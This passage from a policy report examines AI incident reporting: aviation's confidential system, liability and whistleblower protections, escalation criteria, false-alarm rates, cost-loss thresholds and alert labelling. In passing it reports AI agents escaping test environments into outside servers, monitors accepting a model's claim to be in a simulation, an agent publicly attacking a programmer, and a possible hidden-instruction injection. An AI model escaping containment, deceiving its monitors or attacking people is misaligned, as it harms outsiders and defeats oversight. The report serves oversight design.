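A federal agency's decision not to use its own powers would also leave most of the legal risk in place, because the agency cannot stop a customer from suing or a state attorney general from bringing a case under state law. Only legislation could do that. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main federal protection for companies that exchange information about digital threats. It also covers some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, companies would lose this statutory protection while agencies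 considered a temporary one that they could withdraw.

### How aviation keeps reports away from the regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

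The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
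2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the sender for more detail.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamped as proof of the date.
4. If the report describes a continuing danger, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can correct it. The anonymised report can then enter a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it also waives the sender's fine or suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence. The sender must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation.

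The protection is narrower than immunity because it covers only honest mistakes that people report soon, and the ordinary authorities still handle accidents and crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, which suggests that people trust it. But the total is a poor measure of how often dangerous events occur, because some people report far more readily than others.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

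*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US industries for lessons about AI: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Its framework describes any reporting system by seven choices. The table applies it to NASA's system and to the October practices.

| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system | US practices of October 2026 |
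|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Individual aviation workers, to NASA | Companies, to CAISSI and the NSA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Loss of control by an operator; cyber incidents go to CISA |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Near misses and incidents, with or without harm |
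| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | No promise in National Law Review's summary |
| Action after a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | None set out for the recipients in that summary |

Wei and Heim find that incident reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for companies and another through which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

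The American federal channel currently mixes the two functions. CAISSI belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator, so it could play a role like NASA's. But the SI Force, which the head of the FTC helps lead, oversees the design of the new system. A developer would want to know whether its report could reach the FTC head. Senator Edward Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would separate the functions more clearly. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would create a five-member federal body that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers.

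The other industries also show the value of hearing from several kinds of people. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91% reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and the nuclear industry has three international systems for different types of plant. Poison centres, doctors, farm workers and many government agencies each hold part of the information on pesticides.

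AI incidents leave evidence in similarly scattered places. Duplicate reports in the wildlife records were useful because somebody matched them, but the October practices don't by themselves provide anyone to match reports of AI incidents.

### What protection can cost the victims

The case for protection is strongest for near misses. Suppose an agent finds a way out of its test environment but stops before using it. No outsider is harmed, nobody complains, and the only trace is in the developer's own logs. Without a report, a regulator would probably never find out, so promising not to punish the company gives up very little accountability and may produce a warning that other developers can use.

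The promise has a greater downside once somebody has been harmed. A developer could run careless tests, report each break-in promptly and rely on the reports to escape liability. Regulators might then know a great deal about the problem but have given up the means to correct it. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC made a related objection to a Senate proposal. It asked why senators would limit major technology firms' liability, and the states' power to enforce the law against them, when threats to data security were growing. That proposal is separate from the SI Force's advice, but the objection applies to any liability relief given with nothing required in return.

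A rule modelled on aviation's exclusions would deal with part of this by protecting inadvertent errors but not deliberate or repeated ones. But it would have to specify whose conduct it covers. In the April break-ins, Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open by mistake, while Anthropic later judged that the models had acted recklessly. A company should not escape responsibility for a reckless model just because its staff meant well, especially if it has happened before.

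Confidentiality also works differently for an AI break-in than for a near-collision between aircraft, where the passengers usually have nothing to repair afterwards. The haulage company has a compromised password and a server that somebody needs to check. If the developer reported only to a confidential office, the office could learn from the event while the company remained exposed.

Hiding the reporter's identity would also be harder. NASA receives reports from a very large workforce, so removing a name and a flight number usually protects the sender. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a report about an agent that escaped a particular kind of test might identify its developer to every rival, even without a name.

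Supporters of accountability can fairly reply that audits would produce information without any concession to companies. In the hypothetical calculation, an audit that raised the chance of discovery to 20% would make reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if reporting still cost $3 million. But auditors need to know where to look, and Anthropic's own first search missed a break-in. Auditors would probably be better at checking whether a company reports what it finds than at finding everything themselves.

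On this evidence, the most defensible arrangement would require reports of harm and break-ins and offer confidentiality for reports of near misses. A company that quickly reported an honest mistake could receive leniency, but only after telling the affected party or making a serious attempt to find that party. No government has tried this for AI, so any estimate of how many more reports it would bring is a guess.

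### Protection for employees who report

Aviation protects the individual who reports, whereas the November advice concerns companies. The difference matters when a company decides not to report and one of its engineers disagrees.

California's SB 53 gives some of these engineers legal protection. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish reporting by an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

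The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out many of the developer's staff and an engineer at an outside testing firm. The list of recipients includes neither the victim nor the press, so an engineer who telephoned the haulage company directly would have to rely on some other law. The theft of one delivery schedule also falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

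The EU protects a wider group. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former employees and staff of suppliers. They can report internally or to an authority, and can go public in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, so an engineer who reports a dangerous event that doesn't involve a breach of the AI Act may be less well protected.

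US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. That wording better suits the incidents of 2026, most of which broke no AI reporting rule. The engineer would still have to judge whether one unauthorised login was a "substantial" danger, and her job would depend on that judgment.

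## Deciding which reports become warnings

Whoever receives an engineer's report of an unauthorised login usually has to decide, before all the facts are known, whether it is a fault in one test or the first sign of a problem that other companies need to hear about. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for one version of this decision, whether an incident needs an international response, and proposed eight. These criteria have no legal force, but a national office would need answers to most of the same questions.

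### Eight criteria, in order

A reviewer follows the criteria as a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise together. "Alert" means they should share information or offer help. "Discard" means the incident calls for no international response, though a national one may still make sense.

| Criterion | Question | Next step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
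| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | No: discard. Yes: go on | Records linking the AI system to the event |
| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | Yes: discard. No: go on | What the system was for |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has one of three grave events happened? | Yes: escalate. No: go on | Transcripts, records of access to model weights, proof that the developer can stop the system |
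| 4. Pattern | Does a recent incident share its root cause? | Yes: assess them together. No: assess it alone | Comparable records, often from other companies |
| 5a. Type of harm | Has harm occurred in any of ten categories? | Yes: 5b. No: 6 | Accounts from those affected |
| 5b. Severity | Has harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate. No: 6 | Deaths, losses, numbers affected |
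| 6. Spread | Does harm cross borders, or is it about to? | Escalate, alert or go on | Where the harm is, how it travels, who can contain it |
| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Yes: escalate. No: 8 | What can be repaired, and at what cost |
| 8. Near miss | Could it have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault exist elsewhere? | Both: alert. Otherwise: discard | How the event ended, and who runs similar systems |

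Criterion 1 is easy to meet, since AI need only be somewhere in the causal chain. The reviewer also records confidence as high if somebody observed the AI's role, medium if that role is likely, and low if it is unclear or disputed. Low-confidence cases stay open while somebody looks for more evidence.

Criterion 3 covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers the theft of weights from a model that could greatly help attackers, unless somebody has confirmed containment, and cases where a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. So if containment or control is in doubt, the criterion favours escalating. Gomez and colleagues argue that a developer may see such an event first but usually can't see the harm that follows, so a rule that waits for confirmed harm will often act too late. The American state laws have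 this problem with stolen weights because they wait for confirmed harm.

For criterion 4, the reviewer looks for three kinds of match, each with its own time window:

- a technical match, such as the same model or dataset, within about 30 days;
- a contextual match, such as similar companion chatbots with similar users, within about 60 days;
- a capability match, where separate models behave in the same harmful way, within about 90 days, because such reports take longer to accumulate across companies.

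A single developer can reliably make only the technical match. The windows also look short for the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's January break-in happened at least 60 days before the earliest April break-in. That gap is at least twice the technical window, so a reviewer would have assessed the two separately even if the same network mistake caused both.

Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If harm is still spreading from one country, the reviewer works out whether it spreads through shared software, through people copying a technique, or through the way AI systems and users interact. If it can cross a border by that route, the incident warrants escalation when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and an alert otherwise. A country's inability to cope also justifies an alert. But Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has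 assessed countries' capacity to respond to AI incidents, so a reviewer would have to guess.

Criterion 7 concerns damage that has stopped spreading but can't be undone. The reviewer considers four stages of recovery (halting the process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model or data, and repairing wider losses such as public trust). Gomez and colleagues call the unrecoverable share D, which ranges from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for permanent. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for that stage and the later ones. Since the true value is rarely known on the first day, the reviewer starts with the worst value that fits the evidence. For example, if 10% to 60% of a corrupted dataset may be unrecoverable, the reviewer sets D to 0.6 and lowers it only when better information arrives.

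The criteria do not include intent, because a reviewer can rarely establish it in time and the danger needs a response either way. The US practices of October, however, depend on whether anyone instructed the agent, so an office using both the criteria and those practices would have to respond first and decide on the label afterwards.

### One incident run through the flowchart

In January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the codes that let software into an account. An attacker could have used them to impersonate agents, some of which had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers. Gomez and colleagues assessed the case as follows:

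1. AI was a factor, with low to medium confidence, because this was close to being an ordinary database leak.
2. No exclusion applied.
3. None of the three grave events had happened.
4. There was no earlier related incident, so the case stood alone.
5. There was harm to privacy and some financial exposure, but only at level 2 or 3.
6. The harm was not spreading.
7. No permanent harm had consequences abroad.
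8. With an attacker in place of Wiz, the case could have reached level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness. The result was an alert.

The result depends heavily on the severity rating, which depends on access logs that only Moltbook holds. Gomez and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had got in before Wiz. In a variant where thieves used the tokens to make payments, the severity rose to 4 or 5 and the case escalated. Anyone sending an alert on the first day would have needed to say that no outsider had checked the logs.

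The same steps would probably lead to discarding the report of the break-in at the invented haulage company, because even a worse version of the break-in would be unlikely to reach level 4. That is reasonable when deciding whether governments should mobilise, but the company still has a compromised password. A national office would therefore need a much lower bar for telling victims than for alerting other countries.

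### What ten test cases missed

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten incidents and varied the details to see when the results changed. Five led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a related effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two led to alerts: the Moltbook exposure and an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The other three were discarded, and each exposes a weakness.

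One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. It stopped at criterion 1 because there was no evidence that the accused had used AI. In a variant where AI help was confirmed, the plot met criterion 3 and was escalated immediately. The result changed from the lowest to the highest because of one fact, which the police and perhaps a chatbot's developer would hold. The wording of criterion 1 would keep an unclear case open, but the flowchart has no status for one. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of adding "hold for investigation".

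Another incident was the reported use of AI to select military targets in Gaza. The team estimated that it was the most severe of the ten, but it was excluded at criterion 2 of the flowchart because it was a military case. This is odd, because the written criterion doesn't exclude any domain. The team suggests recording such cases and referring them to another body.

The last was a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker, but the company allegedly did not tell the police because the conversations did not meet its internal threshold for a credible, imminent risk. Criterion 1 excluded the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the attack, not a cause of it. This exclusion is a serious gap for anyone designing a warning system, because the failure was a decision not to send a warning.

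The severity scale also fitted accumulating harms badly. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour. Even with the images assessed together, the case-by-case results put the severity at only level 3, because the upper levels mostly describe tangible losses and a reviewer can't add harm across categories. The scale also didn't account for some of the victims being children. The case escalated because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations, which established that the harm had crossed borders. Harm that accumulates more slowly or less visibly might not leave such clear evidence.

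Psychological harm among chatbot users raises a different problem because it has no start date. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Because these users are spread across many countries, criterion 6 is met every week, and an office must either escalate every week or ignore the result. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal range and escalating when the rate moves outside it. The range would have to be narrow, since each hundredth of a percentage point in OpenAI's figure represents about 70,000 people. Developers would also need to measure the same thing. Anthropic has published rates of "disempowerment" in conversations, such as a distorted view of reality, but these can't be compared with OpenAI's figure.

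A pattern can become apparent only after the time windows have closed. Investigators linked some incidents in the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and the flowchart has no way to reopen an expired window. Much of the evidence came from intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors, so pooling developers' records would not have revealed the link either. Gomez and Machado recommend tracing each type of incident from start to finish and setting the reporting point where somebody can see the trigger, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*.

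Ten incidents are too few to show how often the flowchart would fail, and other reviewers might have answered its questions differently. Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which criterion applied to three of the five escalated cases, including the deepfakes. The results were the same either way, but an office that has to defend a warning needs its reviewers to agree on the reason for it.

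### Why most flagged reports can be false alarms

Reviewers with clear criteria will still raise many false alarms if grave incidents are rare. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, 10 of them grave, and its check catches 90% of the grave reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 grave reports and about 50 others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

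The check flags 9 of the 10 grave reports and 5% of the remaining 990, which is 49.5. Of the 58.5 flagged reports, 9 are grave, or about 15%. A reviewer who assumes that a flagged report is 90% likely to be grave has confused the share of grave reports that the check flags with the share of flagged reports that are grave.

A second check of equal quality helps, provided that it makes its mistakes independently:

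| Procedure | Grave reports flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 of 10 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two checks, both must flag | 8.1 of 10 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Two checks, either may flag | 9.9 of 10 | 96.5 | 9% |

If the office requires both checks to agree, it removes nearly all the false alarms but catches only 81% of the grave cases. If it accepts a flag from either check, it catches almost all of them but nearly doubles the false alarms. It might make sense to use the looser rule to decide which reports a person reads and the stricter rule to decide which become warnings.

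Two reviews are hard to keep independent when both reviewers read the same transcript. If one monitor accepts a model's claim to be in a simulation, as some of Anthropic's monitors did, a second monitor reading the same words may well accept it too. If the second check repeated 40% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, about 20 false alarms would remain, and only 29% of the remaining flags would be correct. Checking the transcript against the network log, or asking the server's owner what happened, is more useful than having another person read the transcript.

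### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether 15% is enough depends on what the recipient would do about it. Let p be the probability of harm if nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L, while acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

act when p > C ÷ L

The invented recipients below use the two probabilities from the previous example, treating a grave report as one that will lead to harm.

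| Recipient and action | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | At 15% | At 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm replaces a password | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Developer pauses an agent for a week | $100,000 | $400,000 | 25% | Wait | Act |
| Hospital takes its scheduling model offline | $900,000 | $1 million | 90% | Wait | Wait |

If the coordinator waits until the probability reaches 77%, the testing firm hears too late to take a precaution that was worthwhile at 1%. If it tells everyone to act at 15%, the hospital may disrupt patients' care for too little reason. So the coordinator should either send the probability and let each recipient apply its own threshold, or send different advice to different groups.

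L includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If replacing the password would stop only half of the possible damage, the testing firm's threshold doubles to 2%. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If $300,000 of the $400,000 loss in the developer's case would fall on outsiders such as the haulage company, the developer's own avoidable loss is $100,000, the same as the cost of pausing. Its threshold is then 100%, and if it considered only its own losses it would never pause. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to warn entirely to the company that owns the agent.

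The rule becomes unreliable for catastrophes. A $1 million precaution against a $10 billion loss is worthwhile once the probability of the loss reaches 0.01%, but nobody can estimate such a small probability from a handful of AI incidents. Criterion 3 avoids the calculation by naming the events that justify immediate escalation. An office could also take cheap, reversible steps first, such as asking a developer to preserve its logs, while it looks for evidence to support more expensive ones.

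### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Low thresholds for issuing warnings produce many false alarms even when everyone applies them correctly, and recipients may then ignore the next warning. The best evidence on whether they do comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed.

University of Washington researchers tested how false alarms affect trust in warnings, in an experiment described by PreventionWeb. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, and some received advice from a decision aid. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that at the normal setting, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, or 64%. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the aid recommended salting 56 times and was wrong 38 times, or 68%. This small increase in the false alarm rate moderately reduced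 participants' trust in the advice and how often they followed it.

Tornado records suggest that the effect can lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in the deadly season of 2011, though one city's experience can't show that false alarms caused the deaths.

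A later survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States found no such effect (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect*). Neither the real false-alarm rate in their county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. They did not know the real rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action.

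Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which depend on more than how people respond to a warning, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. No comparable study has tested AI warnings. Their recipients would often be security teams that handle alerts repeatedly and learn how each one turned out, so their situation is closer to the salting experiment than to that of a household that hears a siren twice a year. A coordinator should therefore probably expect some loss of attention, but the evidence is too weak to justify holding back a warning that passes the cost-loss test.

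UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency from the issuing agency can reduce scepticism and build trust. If an AI warning proved false, that would mean telling everyone who received it that it was false and why it had seemed credible.

### When mandatory reports overwhelm the recipient

Too many reports can also overwhelm a system before it issues any warnings. The best-known example is the CyberTipline, where US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, receives the reports and passes them to the police. It received more than 36 million in 2023. Platforms can be fined for failing to report but risk little by sending a poor report, so they have reason to send anything doubtful.

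A 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the volume of reports overwhelmed police officers but was only part of the problem. Officers struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger, because two reports could look alike and have very different outcomes. Many reports lacked details that would have helped identify a suspect. If a platform did not state that a person had viewed the file, officers might need a warrant before opening it, so one missing answer on a form could delay a case. The total number of reports fell to about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms could now combine reports about the same viral material.

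The narrow state definitions probably protect AI offices from this problem for now, but a much broader reporting duty could quickly create it. If a new law raised the office's reports from 1,000 to 10,000 but the grave ones only from 10 to 12, the same check would produce about 499 false alarms and 11 correct flags, so only 2% of flags would be correct. The two extra grave reports might still be worth having, but only if the office had staff to review some 450 more flags. Broader duties therefore need a required set of facts in each report, a way to merge duplicates, and a separate queue for the few urgent events.

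### Sending the doubts along with the report

By the time a report reaches someone who can act, "the agent probably did this" may have become "the agent did this". Each sender should therefore pass on a level of confidence, the other explanations that fit the evidence, and the finding that would change the assessment. One overall grade isn't enough, because a report usually contains several claims and some are much better supported than others. The testing firm's report from the first invented case might go to the coordinator like this:

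| Claim | Confidence | Other explanation | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logged in to another company's server | High: transcript and network log agree | An engineer used the same password that night | The server's own login records |
| Nobody told the agent to do it | Medium | The configuration file contained an attacker's hidden instruction | A search of the file and everything else the agent read |
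| Other firms are exposed | Low: one further report | The two passwords match by coincidence | The supplier's list of customers who use the template |

The recipients can act on different rows. The server's owner needs only the first row to justify changing a password. An official considering a wider warning depends on the third and should start by asking the supplier for its customer list. Doubts about one row shouldn't delay action on another that is well supported. If Anthropic's July account of its break-ins had given separate confidence levels, readers could have relied on the facts without accepting the explanation.

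PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports the salting researchers' conclusion that a warning works best when it includes the probability of the event. A weather forecaster can estimate that probability from many similar nights, but an AI analyst may have only two similar incidents. Giving a range such as "between 5% and 30%" would then be more honest than giving 15%, and still useful. The testing firm should act at any probability in that range and the hospital should wait at any of them, so only the developer, whose threshold is 25%, needs a better estimate.

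The message should also name the person who will revisit the doubts and say when. A recipient can't tell from a "preliminary" label whether the coordinator has since checked the server's records or stopped looking. In the example, the coordinator could promise an update as soon as the supplier answers, or by Friday if it hasn't.

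## Official and experimental warnings, and how they are labelled

A "preliminary" label helps only if the recipient knows what the sender means by it. Weather agencies deal with this by separating official products from experimental ones. They issue official warnings and forecasts under their formal authority, using a tested procedure, for others to act on. They release experimental products for trial and comment, and these don't replace the official ones. The agencies' rules are in force for weather and space weather but don't bind AI offices, so they are only an analogy for AI.

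### How a weather product becomes official

The National Weather Service's *Products and Services Change Management* (2024) describes the route for almost any new forecast, map or data feed that the US agency wants to give the public:

1. Staff may show outsiders a prototype for up to six months. A notice on it warns people not to rely on it for operational decisions and adds that it may disappear without notice.
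2. After an internal review, a senior official approves a public trial. The agency announces the dates and a contact, and puts the word "Experimental" in the product's name. The trial normally lasts between 30 days and a year.
3. The office that proposed the product then has 90 days to evaluate its scientific basis and the comments. It recommends making the product official, running another trial or dropping it.
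4. Review teams check the science, and also whether the agency has the money and staff to keep the product running. A senior official decides.
5. Users get at least 30 days' notice of the change. The agency updates its written directives and then designates the product as official.

A product must be more than accurate to become official, because the agency defines official products by its "institutional commitment" to deliver them reliably and continuously. An excellent forecast that nobody maintains at weekends should therefore stay experimental. A product can also get a second trial if the first didn't produce enough representative cases, as might happen with a snowfall map tested in a mild winter.

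Two exceptions are useful for AI. When a live trial would be inappropriate, the agency can instead publish a description and mock-ups for comment. This applies to changes to warnings, probably because people could mistake a trial storm warning for a real one. In an emergency, an office may send life-saving information in an unapproved form. It must tell its headquarters as soon as practical, and if it wants to keep using the new form, it must start the normal procedure within 30 days of the emergency's end.

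Under this procedure, the office that proposes a product also writes the first evaluation of it. This weakness would matter more for AI. Weather offices have little to gain from promoting a bad map, and other teams review their work. An AI developer proposing its own monitor would have a commercial interest in the result, so someone else should do the evaluation.

### One case from space weather

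Solar storms create electric fields in the ground that can push damaging currents through power grids. On 4 April 2023 the US Space Weather Prediction Center, which forecasts these storms, released an experimental map of the fields (*New Experimental US-Canada 1D geoelectric field map*, 2023). The map covered the lower 48 states and much of Canada, and updated every minute using magnetic measurements from both countries. The center took comments until 4 May and planned to put the map into operation by 30 June.

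The Space Weather Prediction Center's *Joint US-Canada 1D Geoelectric Field Map goes into SWPC operations* (2023) announced the map's operational release on 21 June, 78 days after the trial began. That is quick for a government procedure, probably because the map extended an existing US product.

After promotion, a new use of the data could still need its own trial. In February 2024, when the centre wanted to add its electric-field models to a web page that power companies already used, the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Deployment of an Update* (2024) announced a 30-day trial of the change. The procedure was still in use in April 2026, when the Space Weather Prediction Center (2026) issued a notice about an experimental model of the upper atmosphere and gave the project leader's name and email address for comments.

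The case also shows how labels can confuse readers. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *Geoelectric Field Map* page, on the centre's testbed site, has a menu that lists a one-minute US-Canada map as "(Experimental)", next to exercises from 2025. The map may be a newer version on trial, or the label may be an old one that nobody removed. Readers can't tell which from the menu alone, but they could if it gave a version number and a date beside the label.

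### WeatherNext 3: accurate, widely used and unofficial

On 3 September 2026 Google launched WeatherNext 3, an AI model that produces a new global forecast every hour. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared the model with a leading AI model from the European weather centre over six weeks in July and August. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of conditions above the surface scored roughly 10% better for the first week ahead. It now supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini app, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

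Google nevertheless calls the system experimental in a notice to users of the data. It says the outputs "do not constitute official weather forecasts, watches, or warnings" and that users should always defer to official alerts. The disclaimer also has a technical basis. Rasp and colleagues scored rainfall forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare in their data for a reliable result. Flood warnings concern heavier rain, so a good average score doesn't show that the model could produce them.

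Yet Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* describes the same model as the company's "flagship operational model". Google seems to mean that the model runs continuously on live data, whereas the National Weather Service uses "operational" and "official" as synonyms. A reader who knows only the Weather Service's usage could mistake a research forecast for an official one. An AI office should therefore avoid "operational" as a status label, since developers use the word for any system in service.

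An unofficial forecast can still influence an official one. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* credits the technology with helping the US National Hurricane Center predict where Hurricane Melissa would come ashore in Jamaica. The center's forecasters can use such a model's output as evidence for a forecast they issue under their own authority.

A weather service can also adopt an AI model outright. Germany's weather service began running its own model, AICON, in September 2025 and made it fully operational on 2 March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) explain in *AICON* that the service's forecasting department checked the model as part of its daily routine. AICON's skill was competitive with that of the service's physics-based model, particularly for near-surface conditions over the short to medium range. Unlike the AI model WeatherNext 3, AICON has a public weather service responsible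 for it.

### The fields of the Common Alerting Protocol

Many public warning systems, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia, use a standard message format that computers can turn into text, speech or a siren. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines it. OASIS is a standards organisation. Seven of the fields matter most here:

| Field | Permitted content | Difficulty for AI |
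|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, exercise, system, test or draft | No value for "experimental" |
| Message type | Alert, update, cancel, acknowledgement or error | "Cancel" can mean two things |
| Urgency | Immediate, expected (within an hour), future, past or unknown | No value for "today" |
| Severity | Extreme, severe, moderate, minor or unknown threat to life or property | Hard to grade an agent that deceives its monitor but does no damage |
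| Certainty | Observed, likely (above about 50%), possible (up to about 50%), unlikely (about 0) or unknown | "Possible" covers both 2% and 45% |
| Expiry | Date and time | Optional; without it, recipients decide when the message lapses |
| References | Sender, identifier and time of each earlier message | Useful only if recipients kept the earlier messages |

The certainty scale is too coarse for the earlier cost-loss example. The testing firm's 1% threshold and the developer's 25% threshold both fall within "possible", so the developer can't use the label alone to decide whether to act. A sender could include the estimated probability in the format's space for additional data.

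The protocol describes the affected area with map coordinates or place names. An AI warning usually concerns a model, a software version or a type of test environment, regardless of location. The area section of the message is optional, so the sender can omit it and list the affected versions in the additional data.

An experimental alert about a real break-in fits none of the five status values. Recipients disregard a "test", a "draft" isn't ready to act on, and an "exercise" is only for the people taking part. An "actual" alert is for everyone who receives it to act on. The sender could add a special code meaning "experimental", but software that doesn't recognise the code may treat the alert as actual. It would be safer to send experimental alerts through a separate channel and begin the headline with "experimental", since some devices display only the headline.

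"Cancel" is ambiguous because a sender may cancel a warning when the danger has passed or when the warning was wrong. According to notes from a 2014 OASIS meeting, cancelling is closer to revoking, and many senders add an explanation. A rewording proposed on the OASIS mailing list would limit "cancel" to false alarms. The protocol has a separate "all clear" value for a danger that is over. The distinction matters because a testing firm should still look for damage after a real danger has passed, but can stop looking if the warning was wrong.

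### Status, sharing and confidence

A recipient needs to know whether a message is live, who else may see it and how strong the evidence is. These are separate facts, and one label can't convey all three.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The message's standing | Official, experimental, exercise, updated, withdrawn |
| Sharing | Who may receive it | TLP:AMBER |
| Confidence | The evidence for each claim | High for the login, low for the shared cause |

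Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for sharing. It is a voluntary convention maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, and has four main levels:

- RED is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER allows recipients to share within their organisation and with its clients, where those people need to know. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
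- GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, such as other security teams, but not publicly.
- CLEAR allows anyone to share it.

People easily mistake secrecy for reliability. An office might mark an unchecked rumour RED to protect its source, and later publish a verified warning as CLEAR. An official who took RED to mean more reliable would trust the rumour over the verified warning. The Common Alerting Protocol separates the two by giving distribution its own field, with the values public, restricted and private.

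Official warnings can also be less certain than experimental ones. An official warning can include a low-confidence claim, as long as the claim is labelled as such. An experimental monitor can detect a login that the server's records later confirm beyond doubt. The monitor remains experimental because one correct alert doesn't show how often it is wrong.

### Two layers for AI warnings

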